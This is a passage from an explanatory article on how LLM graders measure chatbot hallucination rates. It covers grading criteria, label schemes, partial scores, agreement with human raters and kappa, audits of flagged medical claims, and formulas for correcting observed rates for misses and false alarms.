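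Claude Opus 4.7's rate barely changed, and its rates for the other two answering models also stayed within nine points of each other. It seems to have graded for something close to factual correctness even when the prompt defined hallucination as lack of support. A designer who wanted correctness but wrote the faithfulness prompt could have used Claude's rate but not GPT-5.4's. For a designer who wanted faithfulness, Claude may well have been the worse choice. Valjakka and colleagues don't know why the two graders differ.

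Even with a good prompt, passing a check on simple cases is weak evidence that a grader will judge real answers correctly. All seven graders passed a check with six such cases, one for each kind of answer the rules cover. Yet Llama-3-8B, using the correctness prompt, missed 117 of the 153 answers that the annotator had marked as hallucinated.

A close match between two rates can also hide many individual disagreements. Claude's 52.3% is just over one percentage point from the annotator's figure, but the two disagreed on 44 of the 300 answers. Disagreement grew with answer length. The three best graders under the correctness prompt differed from the annotator on 4 to 5% of the shortest answers and on 18 to 19% of the longest ones that weren't cut off.

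### The criterion, not the length of the prompt

The correctness prompt was longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, which could have explained the difference. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured faithfulness prompt and a short correctness prompt, then had GPT-5-mini grade all 900 answers with each of the four prompts. The annotator's rate for these answers was 44.6%.

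| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Correctness | 43.8% | 44.1% |

Changing the criterion moved the rate by about 30 points, while changing the structure moved it by less than six points. The short correctness prompt needed only a two-sentence definition, which ended "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true." An even longer version, with extra rules for unusual references, did not consistently improve the results.

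The experiment that removed elaborations from correct answers supports the same conclusion. It shortened 138 answers from an average of 48 words to 16 without rewording what remained. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini then stopped marking 45 of them as hallucinated and started marking only 4 others.

All of this concerns true additions that a reference happens to omit. The researchers didn't vary the instructions for rounded heights, missing jurisdictions or frictionless pendulums, so the study bears on idealizations only by analogy. Still, if including or omitting one sentence about missing details can move a rate by 30 points, a designer shouldn't assume that graders will all treat "All objects fall at the same rate" the same way without instructions. It is unknown how much a sentence about idealizations would move the rate.

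### Detailed prompts and stricter graders

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared 60 grader designs that combined ten models with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design graded 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with access to the reference answers. Every design's accuracy was between 92.7% and 98.3%. These figures are somewhat inflated because, for 553 of the answers, the researchers treated the verdict shared by at least 90% of the designs as correct.

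The designs differed much more in the direction of their errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a grader's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Leniency was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. At the average accuracy of 96.5%, a grader makes about 21 errors in 600 answers. With the shortest prompt, it accepts about 17 wrong answers and rejects about 4 right ones, which lowers the measured share of wrong answers by roughly 2 percentage points. With the longest prompt, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

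The long prompt here also changed the grading rules, so this result may not contradict the Helsinki finding that prompt structure hardly matters. Under the long prompt, the grader had to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and reject a response for a single critical error even if the final answer looked plausible. A response with the right number and a faulty derivation could pass under the short prompt and fail under the long one. The study can't separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of length.

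The choice of model mattered most. On the 47 answers on which the designs disagreed, two graders that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time. On the 124 answers on which nearly all designs agreed, some models' remaining errors were all wrongful acceptances, while other models' were all wrongful rejections. Lower reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend using short prompts and low reasoning effort where possible, and combining the verdicts of two or three models. Short prompts and low reasoning effort make sense when each question has one clear answer and the grader only has to recognize it. They are riskier for roughly true statements, because a short prompt leaves the model to make the difficult decision of whether such a statement counts as true.

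### Which checks to take away from the grader

Some grading decisions don't need a language model. For example, SimpleQA Verified's prompt reduces the grading of numbers to checking whether they fall within a written range, which a program could also do. The grader itself might be able to sort claims into those that a fixed check can settle and those that need judgment.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether models can do this sorting, though with rules for AI agents instead of factual claims. A few lines of code can check whether "logs are retained for twenty-four months", but not whether "the disclosure is adequate". Four models classified 832 such conditions. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial rules.

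No model was consistently the most cautious. Of 231 conditions from these regulations, GPT-4o labeled 41 as checkable by a fixed procedure and Llama-3.1-70B labeled 145. But of 73 rules written for an AI agent, GPT-4o labeled 62 as checkable and Llama labeled 48. A more detailed rubric with worked examples raised the models' agreement on the regulations to a kappa of between 0.55 and 0.69, but didn't bring their labels closer to the study's reference labels. Those reference labels also came from a language model, so the comparison is weaker evidence.

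If factual claims behave similarly, graders left to decide for themselves whether "Everest is 8,800 m high" needs a numerical check or a judgment about purpose will often disagree. With fixed questions, the designer can make that decision in the answer key, where others can see it and object.

### Two labels, three or four

The simplest scheme has two labels, true and false, and the grader must choose one even when a claim omits a condition or the evidence has gaps. A third label, "cannot be determined", covers gaps in the evidence, as when a response claims that an actor donated to charities and no source mentions it. The third label doesn't fit "The minimum wage in California is $16.90" in reply to someone who hasn't named a city or an industry, because the evidence is complete and shows that the claim is true for some workers and false for others.

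*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied how graders label claims of this kind. The claims come from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset with four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification for people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models given all of this evidence still returned "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

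Three models judged 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, and a majority vote decided each verdict. When the only other option was "not enough information", the vote gave a definite verdict on 88.7% of the claims. Adding a fourth label for conflicting evidence, with detailed instructions for using it, reduced this to 18.7%. Voting contributed to the definite verdicts that remained. In 13 of 27 such cases, one model had declined to give a definite verdict and the other two outvoted it.

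Xu then tested four newer models one at a time, with reasoning off or minimal. Mistral Small 4 gave a definite verdict on 21.3% of the conflicting claims, GPT-5.6 Terra on 29.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30.0% and gpt-oss-120b on 48.0%. The models also gave definite verdicts on 9 to 29% of the 35 claims labelled "not enough evidence", so the problem isn't limited to conflicting claims.

Ordinary instructions would produce higher rates than these. The prompt listed four situations that call for the conflict label, told the models not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted", and gave three worked examples. When Xu replaced all this with a few words of explanation for each label, the four rates rose to between 59% and 64%, so naming a label without defining it achieves little. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well with only the definition and the warning, but the two open-weight models also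 needed the list and the examples.

Stronger encouragement may cause more false reports of conflict. Xu is inconsistent about whether the detailed prompt increased or reduced these reports on one-sided claims, but the figures fit an increase of 2 to 15 claims per 100.

The models could often identify the conflict when asked directly. In a separate query without verdict labels, Xu asked whether the evidence contained material on both sides and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a definite verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. The test wasn't reliable for the other two models. The grader can also be told to list the evidence on each side before choosing a label. For GPT-5.6 Terra, this cut definite verdicts on conflicting claims from 29.3% to 18.0%, but it more than doubled false reports of conflict on one-sided claims,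 from 9% to 20%. Only gpt-oss-120b improved without a measurable downside, and Mistral Small 4 didn't improve.

All these figures depend on the dataset's labels, which may be unreliable, since two reviewers who relabelled 20 of the claims agreed on only half. One reason may be that nine of the 20 had no definite condition for being true, according to a separate reading of the claims without their evidence. Four gave no time, and four used words such as "secure" or "unfair" without a standard. "Conflicting evidence" is a poor label for such claims, because the sources may agree once somebody supplies the time or the standard. A label for missing scope is more useful, especially if the grader also has to name what is missing.

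Verdicts can even depend on which company runs the grader. When Xu sent the same prompt to gpt-oss-120b through two providers, the verdicts differed on 22% of 279 claims. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore name the provider as well as the model and the prompt.

### Partial scores

A designer can let the grader give a score between 0 and 1 instead of adding labels. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) introduces FactForm, a grader for short answers. A model first collects facts from Wikipedia using only the question, so the answer can't influence the search. The model then fills in a form with fixed options, and a program converts the choices into a score.

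| What the form records | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer matches the reference | 1 |
| No match, but the collected facts support the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the collected facts contradict the answer | 0 |
| Less specific than the reference, and the facts don't settle it | 0.85 |
| Only some of the items requested, and the facts don't settle it | 0.6 |
| Different from the reference, no help from the facts, and the model thinks it is correct | 0.75 |
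| The same, but the model is unsure | 0.5 |
| The same, but the model thinks it is incorrect | 0 |
| Several candidate answers | 0.25 |
| No real answer | 0 |

A false statement about the very thing the question asked multiplies this score by 0.25. If *B* is the result and *h* is the model's estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, the final score is

$$s = 0.9B + 0.1h$$

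Suppose the reference is 1 December 1958, the answer is "1958", the collected facts contain nothing relevant and *h* is 0.8. The score is then 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.845.

Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 answers and had people label 400 of them for factual correctness. They measured balanced error, which is the average of the mean score a grader gives to wrong answers and the mean amount by which it marks down right ones. FactForm had a balanced error of 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders. The gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. About 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in the original dataset were factually correct, and graders given only the reference answers tended to reject those too.

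FactForm did worse than a plain correct-or-incorrect grader where the references were good. It had a lower balanced error than its competitors when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash filled in the form, but not when GPT-6.1 Terra did. The exact scores in the table had little effect on balanced error, which stayed between 0.073 and 0.081 across 729 alternative sets of scores.

For a hallucination rate, the bigger problem is that the scores measure different things. The 0.85 stands for a correct answer with less detail, while the 0.75 stands for one the model judges true but can't confirm. An average of such scores may rank systems well, but it doesn't show how many answers were false. The form records why each answer got its score, so a designer can avoid this problem by keeping the form and counting each reason separately.

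Feng and colleagues also found that 79 to 89% of the answers their earlier graders marked "cannot judge" were correct. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and the grader declines to judge 10, of which 8 are correct. If it judges the rest correctly, leaving out the 10 gives a hallucination rate of 31%, and counting them as hallucinations gives 38%. A designer who offers a "cannot judge" label has to decide beforehand how to count those answers.

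### An illustrative instruction

The example instruction below combines the rules from the earlier sections with four labels. Nobody has tested it as a prompt. It assumes the answer key gives the reference, how far good sources differ from it, and the largest error acceptable for the question. The grader assigns the labels, and a program then counts some of them as hallucinations. The designer can therefore change which labels count and recalculate the hallucination rate without regrading.

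> Judge one claim from an answer, using the question, the full answer, the evidence and the answer key. Do not mark a detail false just because the key omits it. Note any date, place, population, definition or condition that the question or the answer sets, and use only evidence that fits. Do not add conditions of your own, except a field's standard conventions. If the claim reports a source, it must not cover more than that source does. Accept a number if it is a fair rounding of the reference, allowing for differences between good sources, and its error is within the key's limit. If the answer says "about", check only the limit. If the question or the answer sets a model, such as "ignoring air resistance", judge the claim within that model. Otherwise, judge it as a claim about real things, and accept a simplification only if its error is within the limit and it would not lead the person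 asking to a false conclusion that matters to the question. Label the claim TRUE or FALSE if the verdict is the same in every case that could apply to that person, MISSING SCOPE if the verdict differs between those cases and the answer does not say what it depends on, or NOT ENOUGH EVIDENCE if the evidence does not settle the claim. Quote the evidence that decided the label and, for MISSING SCOPE, name the missing condition.

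Worked examples helped some of Xu's graders, so the designer could add a few that pair the same claim with different questions. "Water boils at 100 °C" is TRUE if a student asks for the boiling point at sea level. It is FALSE if a cook in La Paz asks how hot the water in an open pot will get. If a cook asks the same question without giving a location, the label is MISSING SCOPE, and the missing condition is the altitude.

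## Checking graders against people and against each other

A designer can't tell from a hallucination rate whether the grader followed its instructions. To find out, the designer needs people to judge some of the same claims, then compares their verdicts with the grader's. The comparison also tests the people, who make many mistakes too.

### Sampling claims and calculating kappa

The sample should come from the answers the grader will score, and it should include plenty of claims the grader rejected. If the grader accepts 95% of claims, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten rejected ones, which is too few to show how often it rejects true claims. A designer can instead draw 100 accepted and 100 rejected claims, then weight the results by how common each kind is.

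At least two people should judge every claim independently, with the same instructions and evidence as the grader and without seeing its verdict. How often they agree gives a standard for the grader. If two people agree on only 80% of the claims, a grader that agrees with each of them on 80% is doing about as well as a person. The Helsinki labelling study had only one annotator, so it couldn't make this comparison.

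Raw agreement looks impressive when nearly all the claims are true, because two people who accept almost everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of claims on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each rater kept the same totals of "true" and "false" verdicts but assigned them to claims at random. Suppose two people judge 100 claims.

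| | B says true | B says false |
|---|---|---|
| A says true | 80 | 10 |
| A says false | 5 | 5 |

Graders A and B agree on 85 of 100 claims. A accepts 90% and B accepts 85%, so by chance they would both accept 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% and both reject 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, a total of 78%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or 0.32. This is rather poor, since a common scale counts 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement.

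If the sample had contained more false claims, the two people might both have accepted 40, both rejected 45, and disagreed on the same 15. Agreement would still be 85%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. Two kappas are therefore hard to compare when the samples contain different shares of false claims. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate agreement and kappa themselves.

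Kappa doesn't show who was right, so somebody also has to read the disagreements and record what caused each one. The grader may have misread the evidence, or the person may have missed it. The two may have used different sources, or the instructions may not cover the case. Replacing the grader helps only if it misread the evidence.

### Faulty labels in fourteen benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, showed that mistakes in human labels can change which grader looks best. They collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, each pairing a statement with a document and a human label for whether the document supports the statement. Four language models graded the examples. The researchers picked out the cases where a model contradicted the label, then used another model to discard those where the grading model's reasoning had gaps. Two of the researchers read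 each of the remaining 344 examples.

The label was wrong in 117 of the 344 cases, and in 68 the label was right and the model was wrong. The other 159 were ambiguous because the two readers still disagreed or found a point debatable.

| Cause of ambiguity | Share of the 159 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 37.7% | The statement gives a person's full name, but the document gives only part of it. |
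| Language | 29.6% | A key phrase has more than one meaning. |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that H₂O is water. |
| Numbers | 10.1% | The document says 1000.3 and the statement says 1000. |
| Other | 2.5% | – |

Only 16 examples involve precision and rounding, but the graders treated them very differently. With instructions alone, OpenAI's o1 accepted all 16 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 11. MiniCheck, a small model trained to check statements against documents, accepted 5. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt reduced the number GPT-4o accepted from 14 to 9. So without a written tolerance, whether a rounded number passes depends largely on the grader.

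Seo and colleagues put the ambiguous examples into a set called GrayFacts. They corrected the labels in the rest to make ClearFacts, which Liu and colleagues later used to test TriQua. Before the cleaning, MiniCheck ranked second of nine graders with a macro F1 of 73.4 (the average of its F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements). On ClearFacts its score rose to 81.2, but it ranked fifth because the larger models improved more. For example, o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

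The cleaning method may have contributed to MiniCheck's fall. The researchers rechecked a label only if a large language model's verdict differed from it, so a wrong label that matched all four models' verdicts would have stayed. Corrections could therefore only move the labels towards the verdicts of large models. The four models used in the cleaning weren't in the ranking, but the ones that overtook MiniCheck are similar. GrayFacts consists of examples whose labels differed from a large model's verdict, which probably explains why o1 scored only 9.4 on it, far below chance.

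Ambiguous and mislabelled examples together made up 16% of the collection, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original benchmarks. Before the review, they had removed about 42% of the examples by having a model read each statement without its document and discard any it judged ambiguous or unverifiable, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." When they ran this filter on 100 statements from each benchmark, it discarded 6 from one and 85 from another. They designed the filter to err towards discarding too many statements, so these counts aren't exact measures of ambiguity. Still, claims that lack context are probably much more common in the original benchmarks than in the filtered collection, where they made up 9%.

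### What 606 flagged claims turned out to be

Medical guidelines seem an easier case, because they state thresholds and recommendations exactly. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested a system that answers questions, checks its own claims and rewrites the ones that fail. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory about four European guidelines, and GPT-4.1-mini then graded each claim against five retrieved passages. The researchers ran the system three times with each of four retrieval methods, and the grader flagged claims as wrong 606 times in total. Many of these flags were for repeated claims, so the table also counts distinct claims.

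| What the audit found | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 59 |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, and the grader was wrong | 235 | 75 |
| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 | 18 |
| The claim is correct under another version of the guideline | 37 | 8 |

Only 47% of the flags, and 37% of the distinct claims, were true errors. Counting every flag as a hallucination would have roughly doubled the error count.

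The 87 flags in the bottom two rows are for unstated scope, so whether the flagged claims count as errors depends on which version of which guideline the person asking needs.

An internist confirmed each of the 59 true errors. In 25 of them a number was wrong, such as a dose or a cut-off, and in 14 a recommendation was too strong, too weak or reversed. Another 8 gave the wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence, 6 applied a correct statement to the wrong population, and 6 cited a part of a guideline for something that part doesn't contain. Most of the errors were close to correct, so a grader with a general tolerance for small differences could easily pass them.

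### Errors among the accepted claims

The audit of flagged claims can't show what the grader missed. To estimate that, the internist judged 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts. The sample came from 300 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 had also graded. GPT-5.4 had disputed 11 of them, and the internist judged all 11, along with 89 of the other 289. Three of the 11 and two of the 89 were wrong. Weighting each group by its size gives

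$$\frac{289}{300}\cdot\frac{2}{89} + \frac{11}{300}\cdot\frac{3}{11} \approx 3.2\%$$

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. All five errors were near misses. Two answers defined a fast heart rhythm as at least 175 beats a minute, while the guideline says 170. That is a difference of only 3%, but the number is a threshold for a medical decision, so rounding isn't acceptable.

A miss rate of 3.2% across the 14,274 claims the grader accepted would amount to about 450 missed errors, compared with the 284 it caught. On this estimate, the grader raised hundreds of false alarms and still flagged too few claims overall. The next section covers how to correct a hallucination rate for both kinds of mistake.

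The false alarms also did damage, because the system rewrote the claims its grader rejected. Of the 75 distinct correct claims that the grader flagged, 15 ended up false and 17 weaker. The grader still flagged 49 genuine errors in the final answers, 17 of them introduced by the rewriting. Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure includes only errors the grader still flagged. The errors it missed would come to roughly one for every four answers, and nothing prompted the system to rewrite them.

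### Two graders can share a mistake

GPT-5.4 also regraded all 606 flagged claims, using the same passages as the first grader.

| | GPT-5.4 rejects | GPT-5.4 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini rejects | 383 | 223 |
| GPT-4.1-mini accepts | 11 | 289 |

Here, "accepts" includes claims that GPT-5.4 couldn't verify. The graders agreed on 672 of 906 claims, or 74.2%. Chance agreement is 47.8%, so kappa is 0.505. The sample contains far more rejected claims than usual. If the agreement rates for claims the first grader accepted and for those it rejected held across all its verdicts, the two graders would agree on about 95% of claims, but kappa would be about 0.48.

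Agreement between the two graders made a rejection more reliable but did not prove that the claim was wrong. Of the 383 claims that both rejected, 234 (61%) were true errors, compared with 47% for the first grader alone. GPT-5.4, the second grader, repeated 113 of the first grader's 235 mistakes. It had also written the answers, so it may have missed some of its own errors when it graded them.

Those 113 cases may not all be grader mistakes. The internist reviewed the claims provisionally labelled as true errors in the audit, but apparently not those labelled as grader mistakes. When two models reject a claim that the audit accepts, the audit may be wrong, or the claim may have more than one defensible reading. Masimov and colleagues plan to look at these cases again.

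Graders with nearly the same accuracy can also reject different claims. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, which had a balanced accuracy of 76.2%, with a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, which had 77.4%. On 5 of 14 datasets, both graders rejected fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. A developer who read the rejected claims to find out what a chatbot gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the grader.

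In summaries and long answers, the graders in this study caught only about half of the unsupported statements that copied most of their wording from the source. A validation sample should therefore include some near copies with one changed detail, such as a different year or a missing "not". Godbole and Jia advise rechecking a grader against people for each new subject and system, because the graders overestimated error rates on some datasets and underestimated them on others.

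### From SAFE to the audits of 2026

In the best-known comparison of a grader with people, SAFE's developers tested it in 2024 on about 16,000 claims that the *FActScore* freelancers had already labelled. SAFE agreed with the freelancers on 72% of them. The developers then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE right in 76.

This doesn't show that SAFE was better than careful people. The freelancers had to use Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web, so some of the disagreements came from differences in the evidence each had. Examining only the disagreements also leaves out mistakes that both made. SAFE's reliance on search snippets led to some odd verdicts. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that repetitive snippets led SAFE to accept that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. The paper's own grader, which ran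 one search instead of five, got this right and agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did overall.

Two audits from October 2026 gave people and graders more similar evidence. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims that VeriScore had graded, using up to ten web search results for each. They agreed on 78% of the claims for which both gave a verdict, with a kappa of 0.50. That is close to the figure for the two cardiology graders, although the samples differ too much for a strict comparison. When the two researchers agreed, VeriScore matched their verdict on 84% of claims, with a kappa of 0.65.

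VeriScore's mistakes were mostly rejections of claims it should have accepted. Where the two people agreed, they confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so the hallucination rates it reports are probably too high. These percentages exclude claims on which the two people disagreed, so VeriScore may do worse on claims that are hard to judge.

The other audit, *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), fixed many of the conditions in advance. Its 1,913 claims come from chatbots' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators judged each claim as of a stated date, using the same set of up to ten web pages. They could also mark a claim as impossible to evaluate, and about 9% of the claims received this label. One example is the claim that the government spends "a large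 budget" on scholarships, which gives no figure or standard of comparison.

Two more people relabelled 50 of the claims, and both their verdicts matched the original on 94% of them. But they were given the passage behind the original verdict, so the test shows that people read the same passage in the same way, not that they would have chosen it. That probably explains much of why agreement was higher than the 78% in the other audit. Disagreement can also be hidden in the final labels, since one annotator's "supported" outweighed two votes for "not enough information".

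Niwa and colleagues then used these labels to test six language models as graders. Their results complicate the advice to show graders the whole answer so that they can see a claim's scope. Adding the question and the full answer to the prompt made the four small models much worse at grading, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed comparatively little. LLM-jp-4, a small Japanese model, went from accepting 54% of claims to accepting 93%, apparently because it treated the surrounding answer as evidence despite instructions not to. A designer can check for this problem by grading the validation sample with and without the surrounding answer.

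### Agreement between professional fact-checkers

Even trained fact-checkers sometimes disagree, so disagreement in these audits need not mean that someone was careless. Studies of how much professional fact-checkers agree have reached quite different results, partly because they measured agreement differently.

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. The two organizations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "half true". An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), put their agreement at a kappa of 0.52. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers*,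 found moderate agreement between the same two organizations about Donald Trump's statements.

By contrast, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found only one conflicting verdict among 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked, after adjusting for minor differences in the ratings. A difference between "mostly false" and "false" counts as disagreement only on a fine scale. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and both organizations may prefer claims that are clearly false.

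*Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) reports 97.9% agreement among social media users who replied to the same post with links to professional fact-checks. Some may have linked to the same article, which would make agreement almost automatic. The majority verdicts of these users matched those of the volunteers who write Community Notes on 80.2% of the posts that both groups checked. Agreement was much higher on posts considered misleading than on the rest.

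These studies suggest that people agree more easily on whether a statement is plainly false than on how misleading a partly true one is. Roughly true statements in chatbots' answers often require the second, harder judgment. Reports of agreement should therefore give separate figures for plain facts, rounded numbers, scope-dependent claims and idealizations, since many easy claims can raise the overall figure and hide poor agreement on the others.

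### Mistake or missing verdict

Raters may disagree about a claim because some of them missed the correct verdict, or because the claim has no single verdict until someone supplies a condition. In the first case, a majority vote or a second look will recover the correct verdict, while in the second, a vote only shows which condition most raters assumed. The interpretation affects a grader's score. If the majority's verdict of "true" is treated as correct, a grader that answers "missing scope" is marked wrong, but it may be right if the majority overlooked the condition.

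Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, provide evidence for both views. They built the dataset now called AmbiFC by turning yes-or-no search questions into nearly 11,000 claims. Annotators judged each claim against separate sections of a Wikipedia article. Agreement was low, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.361. Kappa was 0.522 for the articles' introductions and lower for later sections, where relevant information was harder to find, which suggests that some annotators missed the evidence.

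But carelessness can't easily explain all of the disagreement. Reviewers found that annotators had broken the guidelines in 3.2% of the tasks they checked. If five people judge a section and each has a 3.2% chance of such a mistake, at least one will make it about 15% of the time, yet annotators disagreed on about 37% of the sections. Only a sixth of these disagreements were between "supported" and "refuted". In the rest, people disagreed about whether the section settled the claim.

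The researchers then combined the votes into one label per section, giving more weight to reliable annotators. Even so, 15% of the claims were supported by one section and refuted by another. For instance, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the UK and false in the US. Better annotators wouldn't remove this conflict, because both labels can be correct.

Other work also links disagreement to ambiguity. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) examined whether one sentence follows from another, a task similar to checking a claim against evidence. Individual workers could recognize ambiguous examples, and ambiguity explained much of the variation in their labels. *VeriTrail* (2025) measured agreement with alpha, which also corrects for chance. Alpha fell to 0.38 for claims where at least one annotator had reported being unsure. Uncertainty could come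 from an ambiguous claim or a difficult one, but asking raters to report it is an easy way to find claims to examine.

Most audits collect one verdict per person per claim, which isn't enough to separate error from ambiguity. Asking the same people again after a few weeks would help. Suppose every rater reads a claim in the same way and says "true" with probability *p* each time. Then any two verdicts differ with probability

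$$2p(1-p)$$

whether they come from two people or from one person on two occasions. If half the raters always say "true" and half always say "false", two different people disagree half the time, but nobody disagrees with their earlier verdict. More disagreement between people than within them therefore points to stable differences in how they read the claim or what they know about it. Raters may remember their earlier answers, so the gap between sessions has to be long enough.

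Two further tests can show what causes a stable disagreement. In the first, raters see each other's evidence and judge the claim again. If they now agree, at least one of them had missed something. In the second, a random half of a new group sees the original claim and the other half sees it with a condition added. If the first half disagrees about "All objects fall at the same rate" but the second half agrees when it begins "Ignoring air resistance", the missing condition caused the disagreement.

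| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do with the label |
|---|---|---|
| People change their own verdicts on a second reading | Carelessness or a difficult text | Collect more verdicts and use the majority |
| People agree after seeing the same evidence | Somebody missed a source | Correct the label |
| People agree once the claim has a date, place, tolerance or model | The claim left out a condition | Add the condition to the answer key, or label the claim as missing its scope |
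| People keep their verdicts and still disagree | The instructions lack a rule, or the claim uses a vague term such as "large" | Write a rule and grade again, or leave the claim out and report how many were left out |

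## Calculating and reporting how the choices move the hallucination rate

Only one of the ten statements in the answer to the school student, the one about Einstein's Nobel Prize, is a plain error. Yet the answer's claim-level hallucination rate can range from 10% to 80%, depending on the grading policy. The table starts with a strict policy, which fails every statement that needs a tolerance, an unstated condition or a simplified model, and then loosens it one rule at a time.

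| Policy | Statements that now pass | Still wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reading | Galileo's year and place of birth | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Accept errors of up to 1% | The height of Everest, the distance around the Earth | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Supply the calendar and the air pressure | Newton's year of birth, the boiling point of water | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Accept school idealizations | Falling objects, the pendulum | 2 of 10 | 20% |
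| Accept generics with familiar exceptions | Metals | 1 of 10 | 10% |

The details of a rule also affect the rate. The Everest figure is off by 0.55%, so it would fail under a 0.5% tolerance, and the second rate would become 70%.

The answer as a whole counts as a hallucination under all five policies, because the sentence about Einstein fails under each. Without that sentence, the answer would still count as a hallucination under the first four policies but as free of errors under the fifth.

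The answer was invented, with seven debatable statements out of ten to make the effect visible, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is. In real answers, the gap between a strict and a lenient policy can't exceed the share of claims whose verdict depends on the policy. If that share is 4%, the policy can move the rate by up to four percentage points, which is as large as the entire hallucination rate some developers publish. Measured shifts vary widely. Written number ranges added 1.9 points to an F-score on SimpleQA Verified, while GPT-5.4's figure was 59% under one of the two Helsinki prompts and 99% under the other.

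### False alarms at low error rates

Even after a designer has settled the policy, the grader will apply it imperfectly. Let *t* be the true share of wrong claims, *m* the share of wrong claims that the grader misses, and *a* the false-alarm share, meaning the share of correct claims that it rejects. The observed hallucination rate *o* will then be, on average,

$$o = t(1 - m) + (1 - t)a$$

Suppose a grader misses 20% of the wrong claims and rejects 5% of the correct ones.

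| True rate | Observed rate | Share of rejections that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 36% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 54% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 75% |
| 0% | 5% | 100% |

A model whose true hallucination rate falls from 5% to 2% has eliminated 60% of its errors, but its observed rate falls by only 26%. As models improve, there are fewer errors to miss and more correct claims to reject by mistake, so false alarms make up most of the observed rate.

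The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true hallucination rate is *a*/(*a* + *m*), here 20%. The grader overstates the rate when the true rate is lower than that and understates it when the true rate is higher. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same pattern for accuracy scores in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

### Correcting the rate

Rearranging the formula gives *o* = *a* + *t*(1 − *m* − *a*). To estimate the true rate, subtract the false-alarm share and divide:

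$$t = \frac{o - a}{1 - m - a}$$

An observed rate of 6.5% then becomes (0.065 − 0.05)/0.75, or 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for model graders.

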